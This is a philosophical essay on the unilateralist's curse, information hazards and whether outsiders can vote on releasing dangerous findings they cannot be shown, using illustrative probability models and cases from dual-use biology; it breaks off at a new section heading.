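# Can outsiders judge whether dangerous knowledge should be released when they cannot be told what it is?

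## The setting: several people hold a dangerous finding and any of them can publish it

Some true findings could do great good or great harm if published, and the people who make them have to decide whether to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an invented case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help other laboratories prepare defences, but it might also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. The decision affects many people who had no part in it. The scientists could not easily have consulted them, because explaining the discovery fully enough for them to judge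 might have amounted to publishing it.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form the information takes, and several of the forms occur in the HIV case. The genetic sequence of the variant is a data hazard. The fact that HIV can travel through the air is an idea hazard, even if the scientists publish no methods, because a capable laboratory that knows it is possible may work out the details itself. Even where the data and the idea are already in the open literature, a public dispute about them creates an attention hazard, because it shows an attacker which of many options experts fear.

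The insiders are the scientists who know the finding and could each make it public. Everyone else is an outsider, including the millions of people an epidemic would reach and the virologist down the corridor who has heard nothing. Release means making the content available to anyone who looks for it. An insider makes a narrow disclosure when she shows it only to a limited set of people whom she trusts or who have promised to keep it secret. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) want more options between release and secrecy, such as checking who gets access to a piece of information, because in biology the same result often helps both people who build defences and people who plan attacks.

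Well-informed people can disagree sharply about whether publishing a finding will do more harm or good. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers reported that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues recount that some critics saw the paper only as a danger to society, while some experts who had access to the same paper thought it had helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs.

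### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement of this sort has a predictable effect when any one insider can act alone, and we can use a small model to calculate its size. Suppose N insiders each want to release the finding if and only if release would do more good than harm. Let V* be the true net value of release. Each insider sees only V* plus an error d, which may be positive or negative, and the errors are independent. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x.

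Now let release be a bad idea, so that V* lies below zero. An insider rightly stays silent when V* + d comes to zero or less, which means that her error is no larger than −V*. The probability of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N insiders stay silent is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them publishes, and one is enough. The probability of a wrongful release is therefore

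P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for a finding with V* = −1, so that the harm of release is about as large as a typical error in judging it. A single insider then gets the answer right 84% of the time. The group does much worse:

| Insiders who could release | Chance of a wrongful release |
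|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The article describes the chance of someone publishing as passing 50% with four people, but the formula puts it slightly below 50% with four and above 50% with five. An earlier version of the article, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that this chance approaches certainty as the number of people grows, unless the finding is so bad that no error people actually make could cause it to look good.

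This is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so the act happens too often. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it and overpay. The problem arises in the model even though nobody's estimate is biased towards release. The average of the five estimates would be a good guide to V*, but the outcome depends on the highest, which with these errors overshoots V* by about 1.16 on average, so at least one person will tend to judge a finding worth −1 to be slightly beneficial.

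The errors hardly matter when release is a good idea. With V* = +1 and the same five people, the world loses the benefit only if all five underestimate the finding's value enough to hold it back, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Errors that are symmetrical for each person therefore bias the group toward release.

The formula overstates the risk for laboratory colleagues who trained together and read the same papers, because it treats their errors as independent and they will tend to err together. Wider disagreement raises the risk, and if the standard deviation of the errors is 2 instead of 1, the five-person figure rises from 58% to 84%. The model also has each insider act directly on her own estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that a rational insider would first allow for the fact that her choice matters only if nobody else has released the finding.

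Real cases rarely fit the model exactly. Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. Each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more damage than publication would. A newer candidate is the synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox, which a research team assembled from gene fragments ordered by mail. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) treats the episode as an instructive example of an information hazard, and Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether it was also a case of the curse.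 Two rejections followed by an acceptance would fit, but journals reject papers for many reasons, and the rejections are evidence of the curse only if the editors were judging the danger.

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block an act that needs everybody's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel will let the dead god Baldr go if all things weep for him, and a single giantess refuses. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has the same power through its veto. If five people each hold a veto over the release of a good finding with V* = +1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly uses it is again 57.8%. So a laboratory that adopted the rule "we publish only if all of us agree" would release too few findings instead of too many. It might still prefer that mistake, since the group can reconsider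 a refusal next year, but nobody can recall a published sequence.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good and could each release or block a finding alone. Each person should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that if everyone in the group did the same, there would be neither too many nor too few releases. The principle sets a target for the group but leaves open how each member should reach it.

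The principle is hard to reconcile with some of the history of science. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that it could seem to require Galileo to heed the Church and stop promoting the heliocentric theory. An essay against the argument, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the 2016 article drops Galileo along with most of the discussion of what science owes to people who acted alone. In both versions, Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars of past ages may have deferred to authority so heavily that the curse was a useful counterweight. The second reply is a significant concession, because it implies that lifting the curse could make matters worse in a field that already leans towards silence. Biology does not look like such a field, since funders increasingly require researchers to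 make their data public and, as Lewis and colleagues remark, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. A mistaken release of airborne HIV could also do more harm than a mistaken theory of the planets would have done.

The most natural way for insiders to comply is to share their data and reasoning until they agree, which Bostrom and colleagues call the collective deliberation model. This can work up to a point inside the HIV laboratory, because everyone there already knows the finding, though people who have heard all the same arguments may still disagree. It can't be extended to outsiders at large, because they would need to see the data to weigh them, and sharing the data that widely would itself release the finding.

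Even insiders can face this obstacle when they do not know who the others are. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission releases more neutrons than it uses up, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could learn the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell no one. To compare views with them, he would have had to look for them and tell whomever he found. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German nuclear threat, which is the kind of error that d represents in the model. Telling a few people eases the problem, but the discussion can include only as many people as can keep a secret.

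Under a second approach, the meta-rationality model, an insider who learns that her equally able colleagues judge the finding differently should treat their disagreement as evidence and revise her own estimate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. The curse would vanish if insiders met those conditions, but they seldom will, because people have different priors and making each person's honest estimate common knowledge can be as hard as sharing the data. Insiders can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by reasoning about the case in which their own choice decides the outcome, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation.

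The moral deference model, whose slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", changes what insiders do without changing what they believe. An insider may still think that release would be good but hold back because she accepts a norm that gives the decision to the group or to one of its members. Almost any such norm removes the bias. Bostrom and colleagues offer a deliberately silly one, in which the tallest person able to act decides for everybody. In the five-person example, that rule cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 58% to 16%, the error rate of one person judging alone. No laboratory would accept the rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment.

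### Three norms of deference

The more serious proposals begin with deference to existing institutions, such as laws and professional customs, wherever the curse would lift if everyone deferred. People already partly accept these rules, so the norm requires little change. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the original article's argument but thinks that institutions often prevent the curse unprompted. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch what she may have missed. He expects the curse to matter most where society has built no such safeguards: rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Airborne HIV could fall into all three categories. National law also does little to prevent release when laboratories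 in several countries hold the finding, since the country whose government thinks best of release is the most likely to permit it.

Where institutions fail, the insiders can hold a majority vote among those able to release the finding, abide by the result and urge the others to do the same. The outcome then depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest. On the assumptions used above, three or more of five people will wrongly favour releasing the V* = −1 finding only about 3% of the time, whereas it would be released 58% of the time if each acted alone. A majority will also wrongly withhold the V* = +1 finding about 3% of the time, which would almost never happen if each acted alone. The vote is still the better choice unless the benefits of release far exceed the harms. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly finds that even insiders who reason flawlessly, but separately,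 about their own position make far more mistakes than a majority vote would.

Insiders can hold a ballot only if they can find and talk to one another. For those who cannot, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm under which each insider releases the finding if and only if she judges that a majority of those able to release it would vote in favour. If every insider predicts this hypothetical vote correctly, the result is the same as that of a real one. If they predict badly, for example because each assumes that the others think as she does, the norm still helps somewhat, provided that the most hopeful insiders realise how hopeful they are.

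Both voting norms count only the insiders' votes. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the people the act would affect should also vote, which for an airborne form of HIV would mean nearly everyone. But outsiders would be voting on a finding whose content they do not know. Bostrom and colleagues explain in a note to the 2013 version that the insiders cannot tell them, because doing so would itself release the finding and leave nothing to vote on. Outsiders would therefore have to take part in the decision without knowing the content, and it is not obvious that they can.

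## The argument that outsiders cannot judge, premise by premise

The note of 2013 is only a few sentences long. Written out in full, the argument in it has four steps:

1. Whether release would do more good than harm depends on the content of the finding.
2. Outsiders do not know the content.
3. Nobody can tell them the content without releasing it.
4. So outsiders cannot judge whether the insiders should release it.

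Bostrom and colleagues assert all three premises but do not go so far as to conclude that outsiders cannot judge at all. They say that outsiders lack "a crucial piece of information", and present this as a problem with giving them votes. The stronger conclusion would leave the decision to the insiders, however many other people it affects. Each premise is true of some findings and only partly true of others, and the conclusion does not follow even when all three hold.

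### What the value of release depends on

The HIV scientists know the sequence of their virus, how long it survives in air and how hard it was to make. They can use these facts to work out what a skilled person could do with their paper, but not whether any such person wants to do it or whether the laboratories that build defences would have any use for the result.

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how much an assessor would need to know. The standard method multiplies the probability of an event by its consequences, so assessing a biological finding means estimating the chance that unspecified people will use it to build an unspecified weapon at some unspecified time. Practising scientists often know little about what such people want or can do, and Rappert reports the same criticism of university laboratory safety committees. An intelligence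 agency that has never heard of the finding may know far more about who is looking for one.

Insiders can also be wrong about the benefits. Researchers who wanted to resume experiments on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets called the work essential for pandemic preparedness. Suk, Bartels and colleagues (2014), in *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health*, doubt that it would have helped most countries soon. A health ministry can watch for dangerous mutations only if its laboratories collect and sequence samples from patients, and many do not. A public health official can say whether hers do without knowing which mutations the researchers found. Suk and colleagues, who work at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, add that hopeful forecasts help researchers win funding and get past regulators, so the people closest to a finding may also be the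 most likely to oversell it. They suspect that insiders overestimate the danger too, because copying an advanced experiment takes hands-on skills that people can't learn from a published protocol.

None of this proves that outsiders should decide. Most people are neither health officials nor intelligence analysts, and those who are could tell the insiders what they know. A health official can explain to virologists what clinics need without learning anything dangerous. The insiders could listen to everyone and then decide by themselves.

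That works less well than it sounds, because insiders have to ask the right questions, and a precise question can reveal the finding. If a virologist asks a hospital how it would cope with airborne HIV, the staff can more or less infer what has been discovered. Part of the value of release also depends on judgments that facts can't settle. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk of an epidemic is worth accepting for how much better a chance of a vaccine, and knowing the sequence doesn't help them decide. Rappert cites work by Bezuidenhout, who observed and interviewed scientists in sub-Saharan Africa. They tended to regard deliberate misuse as hypothetical, worried more about how their laboratories disposed of waste, and judged research by whether it addressed present disease. They weigh the dangers and benefits of biology differently from most participants in the Western debate, and showing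 them more data could not settle that difference.

### Whether scientists or others should assess the uses

Douglas, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, asks in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) who should carry out a "use assessment". This means working out how people are likely to use a piece of knowledge and deciding, partly on that basis, whether to go ahead. Many scientists have thought they need not do this. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you do it first and argue about it afterwards.

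Douglas thinks the most promising defence of that attitude is a division of moral labour. A lawyer argues for her client and leaves the court to reach a just verdict. Similarly, scientists might pursue the truth and leave questions about how their findings are used to public bodies, which could bring together scientific, security and ethical expertise. These bodies could also assess whole kinds of research at once, so that each laboratory would not have to do its own assessment.

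If that is right, outsiders can do much of the judging without knowing what any particular finding is. Douglas imagines an agency that advises on how people are likely to use various types of knowledge. A scientist would predict what her work might reveal, look up the advice for that type of knowledge and decide whether to rely on it. Only she, as the insider, can match her finding to a type, but she can leave the study of misuse to specialists.

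Douglas doubts that scientists can hand over the whole task. The arrangement depends on public bodies doing their share, and when he wrote, ethics committees mostly examined how researchers carried out a study and seldom considered how others might use the results. Most funders did not consider misuse either. He argues that even if every institution did its job, a scientist who sees a clear and severe danger should make at least a quick assessment of her own, since a little effort might prevent serious harm. Airborne HIV is plainly such a danger. An agency that judges cases by type would also find it hard to assess, because nobody has dealt with anything like it before.

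### What a description gives away

Outsiders by definition do not know the content, but they may still know something about it. Anyone who reads "We have made a form of HIV that spreads through the air" knows enough to have a reasonable opinion about publication, even without the sequence and the method, which most voters could not interpret anyway. Whether insiders can safely share that sentence depends on what makes the finding dangerous, and the answer differs between the data, idea and attention hazards in Bostrom's longer list.

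With a data hazard, a description informs voters without helping attackers much. In 2013 researchers published a paper on a new type of botulinum toxin for which no effective treatment existed. Rappert recounts that they consulted several US government agencies, and that the journal agreed to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, which the researchers meant to withhold until someone had developed an antitoxin. Outsiders could still learn that the toxin existed and that doctors could not treat it, which put them in a fairly good position to judge whether the sequence should be published too.

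With an idea hazard, describing the finding may be enough to reveal it. Bostrom's example is growing bacteria in a medium where the antibiotic concentration rises gradually from place to place, so that resistant strains evolve. A trained person who hears this can work out the rest. The insiders could give a vaguer description, such as "a method of making bacteria harder to treat", but each detail they remove to protect the public also leaves voters with less information. If they remove enough, voters will know only that a biological finding might be very good or very bad, which gives them no basis for deciding whether to publish it.

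With an attention hazard, the content is already public, so outsiders could in principle read it before judging. The danger is that public debate draws attention to it, and even a ballot that doesn't describe the content would draw some. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and he recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also lists a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people become targets because of what they know. Scientists who announced a vote on a secret finding would show hostile intelligence services whose computers to break into.

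What people can learn from a description depends as much on who they are as on what it says. A virologist who learns that airborne HIV exists can estimate how dangerous it is and can probably also guess where in the genome to look for the change, while a bus driver can do neither. This overlap between the ability to judge and the ability to misuse is a small problem for data hazards, because the virologist can judge the danger from a summary but would need the sequence to make the virus. It is a large problem for idea hazards, because insiders cannot inform a group competent to judge the idea without also informing people who could use it in an attack. The argument that outsiders know too little to judge is therefore much stronger for ideas than for data. It is weakest in crowded fields. Rappert notes that when someone raises an alarm about a paper, others often answer that earlier work had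 already pointed the same way, and in that case many experts outside the laboratory already know much of the content.

### How many people the insiders can tell

The premise that telling outsiders amounts to release is true of outsiders as a whole, but insiders can still brief a group of ten in confidence. Committees already read dangerous papers privately, and cryptographers can prove some facts about a secret while hiding the rest. Insiders can also disclose in stages, as the botulinum researchers meant to do by withholding the sequence until there was an antitoxin.

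Narrow disclosure becomes risky as the group grows. Suppose each person told the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 9.6% with ten people, 39.5% with fifty, and 63.4% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, and careful selection would lower it, but a panel large enough to represent everyone an epidemic might reach would need extraordinarily discreet members.

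Telling more people the content also worsens the unilateralist's curse, even if nobody is careless or corrupt, because everyone who learns it becomes an insider. If three scientists consult two officials and leave them free to do as they think best, the chance that someone releases a finding with V* = −1 rises from 40% to 58%. Consultation therefore makes a wrongful release more likely unless the newcomers agree to abide by a common decision. The scientists have some leverage, because they can ask for that promise before they share the finding.

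### Arrow's buyer

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow 1962) describes a similar paradox in the demand for information. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth to him until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. All three premises of the argument about outsiders have a counterpart here. The value depends on the content, the buyer does not know the content, and the seller cannot show it to him without giving it away.

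Arrow suggested that a buyer might still decide by going by the average value that information of the same class has had in the past. Such a buyer will make mistakes, and Arrow expected the market as a whole to buy too little information and allocate it badly, but the buyer's judgement is still better than a guess. A voter could judge a dangerous finding the same way, by asking how earlier findings of that sort turned out. She would have less to go on than Arrow's buyer because, as Rappert says, there have been few biological attacks in recent years and any government with a weapons programme hides it. Averages are also a poor guide to a finding that alarms its own discoverers.

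The two cases differ in who loses when the information gets out. Arrow's seller can no longer charge for it, but society as a whole loses little once the information exists. Arrow held that information that costs nothing to transmit should ideally be free to everyone. If the HIV scientists show their sequence too widely, they may lose nothing themselves, but the people who catch the virus are harmed.

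The commercial remedies for Arrow's paradox are therefore of limited use for dangerous knowledge. Arrow remarked that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information, since the buyer could then look first and pay later. Patents give inventors such rights, though imperfectly, but a patent on airborne HIV would not deter a terrorist. Firms also let buyers inspect secrets under contract and sue them for damages if they talk, but no sum of money could compensate for an epidemic. Both remedies assume that the owner can recover what he loses through a leak. Because that isn't possible here, insiders could use them only with people they would have trusted anyway.

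### From ignorance to a less accurate judgement

Even if all three premises hold, and outsiders have only a vague description and no prospect of a better one, it doesn't follow that they cannot judge. That conclusion also requires that nobody can judge without crucial information, but people constantly do. Douglas gives the example of a government deciding whether to let manufacturers sell arms to rebels in a civil war. It can't know how the rebels will eventually use the weapons, but few people would accept this as a reason for ignoring the question. He makes the same point about science. If there is a clear route from a piece of knowledge to a weapon, and evidence that some group wants that weapon, then misuse is more likely than it would otherwise be, however uncertain everything else remains.

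Douglas was answering the claim that even those who have the knowledge cannot predict its future uses. Outsiders face that uncertainty and also don't know the content, so their judgements will be worse than the insiders'. The question is how much worse, and whether large numbers of voters can make up the difference.

Bostrom and colleagues support majority votes among insiders by appealing to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' chances of being right are independent, then the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Even eleven independent voters who are each wrong 25% of the time will produce a wrong majority only 3.4% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also cite results that relax the theorem's assumptions, so that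 voters need only be competent on average and their votes can be somewhat correlated.

The outsiders have all read the same description, which correlates their votes in a more damaging way. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), the jurors' votes depend on the truth only through their shared evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically less than 1. *Jury theorems*, a survey of the field, similarly concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications.

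Outsiders have only the evidence that insiders chose to give them. If the summary omits that the virus dies within seconds in sunlight, every voter will overestimate the danger, and adding more voters won't help. Insiders also share laboratory data and often the same training, and Dietrich and List expect shared evidence to limit the accuracy of many expert panels too. The insiders' limit should be higher than the outsiders', because their evidence is better.

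### Three insiders and a large electorate

A small extension of the earlier model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose there are three insiders, whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Each outsider's error has a private part, which differs from person to person, and a shared part with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the same for all outsiders because they rely on the same description.

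In a large electorate the private errors cancel out and the shared one remains, so the majority favours release whenever V* plus the shared error is above zero. If V* = −1, the majority wrongly favours release when the shared error exceeds 1, which is two thirds of its standard deviation. The chance of that is 25.2%. One outsider judging alone, who also has a private error with a standard deviation of 1, would be wrong 29% of the time. Asking millions of people instead of one therefore lowers the chance of error by only about four percentage points.

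Assume that everyone abides by the result when there is a vote. The three ways of deciding then compare as follows:

| Who decides | Wrongful release, V* = −1 | Wrongful silence, V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three insiders | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| A large outsider vote | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| A majority of the three insiders | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The insider majority clearly beats the outsider vote. But insiders may be unable or unwilling to hold a ballot, and then the choice between an outsider vote and lone action depends on how bad each mistake is. Let R be the cost of a wrongful release and S the cost of a wrongful silence, and suppose that V* is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The expected costs are

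lone action: ½ (0.404 R + 0.004 S)

outsider vote: ½ (0.252 R + 0.252 S).

The outsider vote does less harm on average when 0.152 R is greater than 0.248 S, so a wrongful release must be more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongful silence. The model sets V* at −1 and +1, which makes the two mistakes equally harmful, and the three insiders then do better by acting alone. Anyone who prefers the outsiders therefore needs another reason to fear release. For a pathogen, the obvious reason is that nobody can take back a publication.

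These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how badly outsiders misjudge findings they cannot see, so the shared error of 1.5 is only a plausible choice. If a better description reduced that error to about 1.2, the outsider vote would match lone action even at equal costs. If instead the description made every finding look half a unit better than it is, perhaps because the scientists who wrote it were eager to publish, the electorate would wrongly favour release 37% of the time rather than 25%.

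The comparison also depends on the number of insiders. With four, the outsider vote is preferable once a wrongful release is about as bad as a wrongful silence. With five, it is preferable even if a wrongful release is only 0.8 times as bad. Each additional person who can publish alone makes lone action more dangerous but doesn't affect the outsider vote. So as more people hold a finding, outsiders' lack of knowledge becomes a weaker reason to let each insider decide alone.

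Outsiders can also improve a decision they would make badly alone. If the three insiders average their estimates and act on the result, they will be wrong 4.2% of the time in either direction. If they give the outsiders' estimate a weight of 13%, that figure falls to 3.2%, even though the outsiders' error is larger than any single insider's. The improvement depends on the outsiders being wrong for different reasons than the insiders, as a health official who knows the clinics but not the virus might be. Outsiders who know only what the insiders have told them will repeat the insiders' mistakes.

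## The informed hypothetical vote: what exactly the experts are to imagine

Voters who have only a description of a finding will share any mistake the description leads them into. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest avoiding this by telling outsiders nothing and having the insiders imagine that other people know the content. The HIV experts would imagine that others know how to make the virus airborne, then ask whether a majority of those people would vote to release the method in the actual world, where hardly anyone knows it. The suggestion takes up three sentences of an endnote. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that there "may be a way out of this difficulty", and they neither test the idea nor defend it against objections.

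The note proposing the imagined vote is easy to overlook. The working paper has two endnotes numbered 26 but only one mark in the text, at the end of a paragraph about people who could not release the finding themselves. One note sets out the problem that outsiders don't know the content, and the other offers the imagined vote as an answer. The repeated number is probably a slip, since the answer refers back to "the case just described" and reads like a continuation. Bostrom and colleagues submitted the later article to *Social Epistemology* in November 2014, and it appeared online in January 2016. The matching paragraph there has no note mark. In the article's main text, they still suggest that insiders might imagine a vote among everyone the decision affects, but they don't explain there how people could vote, even in imagination, on something they don't know.

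One of their examples needs that explanation. In both versions they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. They presume that most of his colleagues with access to the papers would have voted against the leak, and suggest that many outsiders might have voted for it. But those outsiders had not read the papers, so an imagined vote among them makes sense only if Ellsberg first imagines that they had.

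If insiders could correctly predict the informed vote, decisions would be wrong much less often. In the earlier model, a large outsider vote wrongly favoured release 25% of the time. If knowing the content cut the standard deviation of the voters' shared error from 1.5 to 0.5, that figure would fall to about 2%. Some shared error would remain because all the voters would rely on the same laboratory results.

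### The procedure

Bostrom and colleagues do not break the suggestion into steps, but an insider who wanted to follow it would have to do five things:

1. Fix the electorate, by deciding whose votes count.
2. Give the electorate the content in imagination.
3. Keep the actual world as the thing voted on, so that the voters decide whether to release the finding in a world where only the insiders know it.
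4. Predict how many would vote for release and how many against.
5. Act on the prediction, by releasing the finding if and only if a majority would be in favour.

Under the norm for insiders who cannot reach one another, each insider also predicts a vote, but the voters are other insiders, who already know the finding. Most of them will have formed an opinion about it, so she is guessing at existing opinions and could check her guess if she ever met them. Outsiders have no opinion about airborne HIV because they have never heard of it. The insider has to work out what they would come to think if they knew, and nobody can check her answer without telling them.

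The insiders have to imagine that the voters understand the dangerous information as well as having it. The HIV genome is nearly ten thousand letters long, and a bus driver who received an altered version would learn nothing from the sequence alone. The insiders therefore have to imagine that he also knows what it means: how far the virus spreads, how hard it is to make and what it would do to a city. Each addition makes him a better judge but less like the real bus driver. If they add all of virology, they are imagining an electorate of virologists rather than the public, and could ask their colleagues instead.

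The insiders also have to decide how the imagined voters learned of the finding. It is better to imagine that each voter learns the content today, votes at once and then forgets it. She then knows what the insiders know about the virus and, like them, has to guess at the consequences. If the insiders instead imagined that somebody had published the finding a few years ago and the news had spread, the voters would also know how publication had turned out. Voters who had seen no attack follow would reasonably conclude that release was safe, although their only evidence would be a history that the insiders had made up.

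Whether the voters may talk to one another matters for a similar reason. In a real debate, an intelligence analyst could tell the others that a certain group was looking for this sort of virus. The insiders don't know what she would say, so they can't include it in the debate they imagine. They can give the imagined voters their own knowledge, but not anything that only outsiders know.

In the fourth step the insiders predict votes, though they could instead try to predict how good or bad each person would think release was. In real groups, people who pool their estimates do only slightly better than people who vote yes or no, according to *Unilateralist*, a summary of the results posted to the ExI mailing list in December 2012. That comparison assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity, the value of release to the world as a whole. If people voted on their own prospects instead,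 a count of the votes would not show that some of them stood to lose far more than others.

### Why the voters decide about the actual world

Bostrom and colleagues take the most care over the third step, and spend the last of their three sentences on it. They want a hypothetical vote about what to do in the actual world, not about what to do in the hypothetical world. An insider could easily confuse the two.

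A harmless example from Bostrom and colleagues shows the difference. A sports team is planning a surprise birthday party for its coach, and one player thinks it would be more fun to tell him in advance. The coach is the person most affected, but nobody can ask him without spoiling the surprise. So the player imagines that the coach already knows. She could then put either of two questions to him:

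- The imagined-world question: now that you know, should we talk to you openly about the party?
- The actual-world question: should we tell the coach who doesn't know?

The coach would probably say yes to the imagined-world question. In that world he already knows, so the surprise is gone and the players could stop whispering and let him choose the cake. If he enjoys surprises, he will say no to the actual-world question, because he doesn't know yet and can still be surprised. The player is deciding whether to tell the real coach, and only the actual-world question is about him.

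The same thing happens with airborne HIV. Suppose that publishing would do 3 units of good by helping laboratories prepare defences and 5 units of harm by helping attackers. Voters who understood this would reject release in the actual world, where its value is −2. Now suppose they vote on release in their imagined world, where everyone already knows the method. Attackers would gain nothing from the paper. Defenders might use an official version to check a detail, a benefit we can value at 0.1. These voters would approve publication by a wide margin, and an insider who took that as permission to publish in the actual world would do great harm.

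The confusion can also lead insiders to withhold something useful. Suppose chemists discover that two common cleaning products slowly give off a poisonous gas when people store them together. A few criminals might exploit the fact, but most people would separate the bottles. If everyone had already separated their bottles, they would see no point in an announcement and might vote against paying for one.

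| Finding | Value of release in the actual world | Value of release where everyone already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne HIV | 3 − 5 = −2 | +0.1 |
| Gas from cleaning products | 4 − 1 = +3 | −0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but those in the last column will be close to zero for any finding, because release changes almost nothing where everyone already has the content. The vote then depends on minor matters such as the cost of printing, and its result is unrelated to whether release would be good in the actual world.

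Few insiders would make the mistake so plainly, but they may be tempted to ignore the time the world would need to adjust. Attackers would read the paper on the same day as hospitals, and hospitals would need much longer to act on it. An insider who imagines that everybody already understands the virus as well as the experts do might conclude that publication would be safe, because hospitals would have prepared for it and suppliers would be watching for suspicious orders. That may well be true of a world that has had years to adjust.

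The imagined voters should compare release now with whatever will probably happen in the actual world if the insiders stay silent. The secret may not last, because another laboratory may make the same discovery next year. If rediscovery is likely, silence protects people for a shorter time, and the case for publishing the defences early becomes stronger.

### Advisers who know more than the person they advise

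Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to say what is good for a person. People often want things that are bad for them because they are missing some fact, so a natural suggestion is that a person's good is whatever he would want if he were fully informed. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

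Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. The two can differ because being informed changes what a person needs. Lonnie, an ill traveller who does not know what is wrong with him, has good reason to see a doctor. But if he simply adopted the wants of Lonnie-Plus, who is fully informed and needs no diagnosis, he would not go.

Michael Smith (1995) draws a related distinction in *Internal Reasons*, between treating one's ideal self as an example and treating him as an adviser. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were perfectly rational, he would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. But if the angry player follows this example, he may lose control once he is within reach of his opponent. His calm self, knowing how angry he is, would advise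 him to leave the court. In Smith's terms, the adviser is in the evaluating world, the possible world where the player is perfectly rational, and judges what the player should do in the evaluated world, where he is angry.

In the HIV case, the informed public is the adviser. Its members know the finding, and they judge what the scientists should do in a world where hardly anyone knows it. An insider who asks the imagined-world question instead treats them as an example to follow. She sees that they can discuss the virus openly, because everyone in their world already knows the finding, and concludes that she can too.

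Bostrom and colleagues need much less from their imagined vote than Railton needs from his informed self. Railton is explaining what a person's good consists in, so a single clear case in which the informed self gives the wrong answer would count heavily against his account. Bostrom and colleagues are offering a way to make a decision, and a vote that gave bad advice in one case out of ten might still be better than letting the most optimistic insider decide. The imagined voters also have less to learn. Connie Rosati (1995) objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that someone who knew everything about all the lives open to her might change so much that her present self would have no reason to trust her judgement. A voter who learns about one virus will remain much the same person.

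On the other hand, each of Railton's advisers advises only his own less informed self, as when Lonnie-Plus recommends that Lonnie drink clear fluids. In the imagined vote, a majority of informed people also decides for the minority, so even perfect advisers would not settle whether the minority has to accept the result.

### Which facts change when people learn the secret

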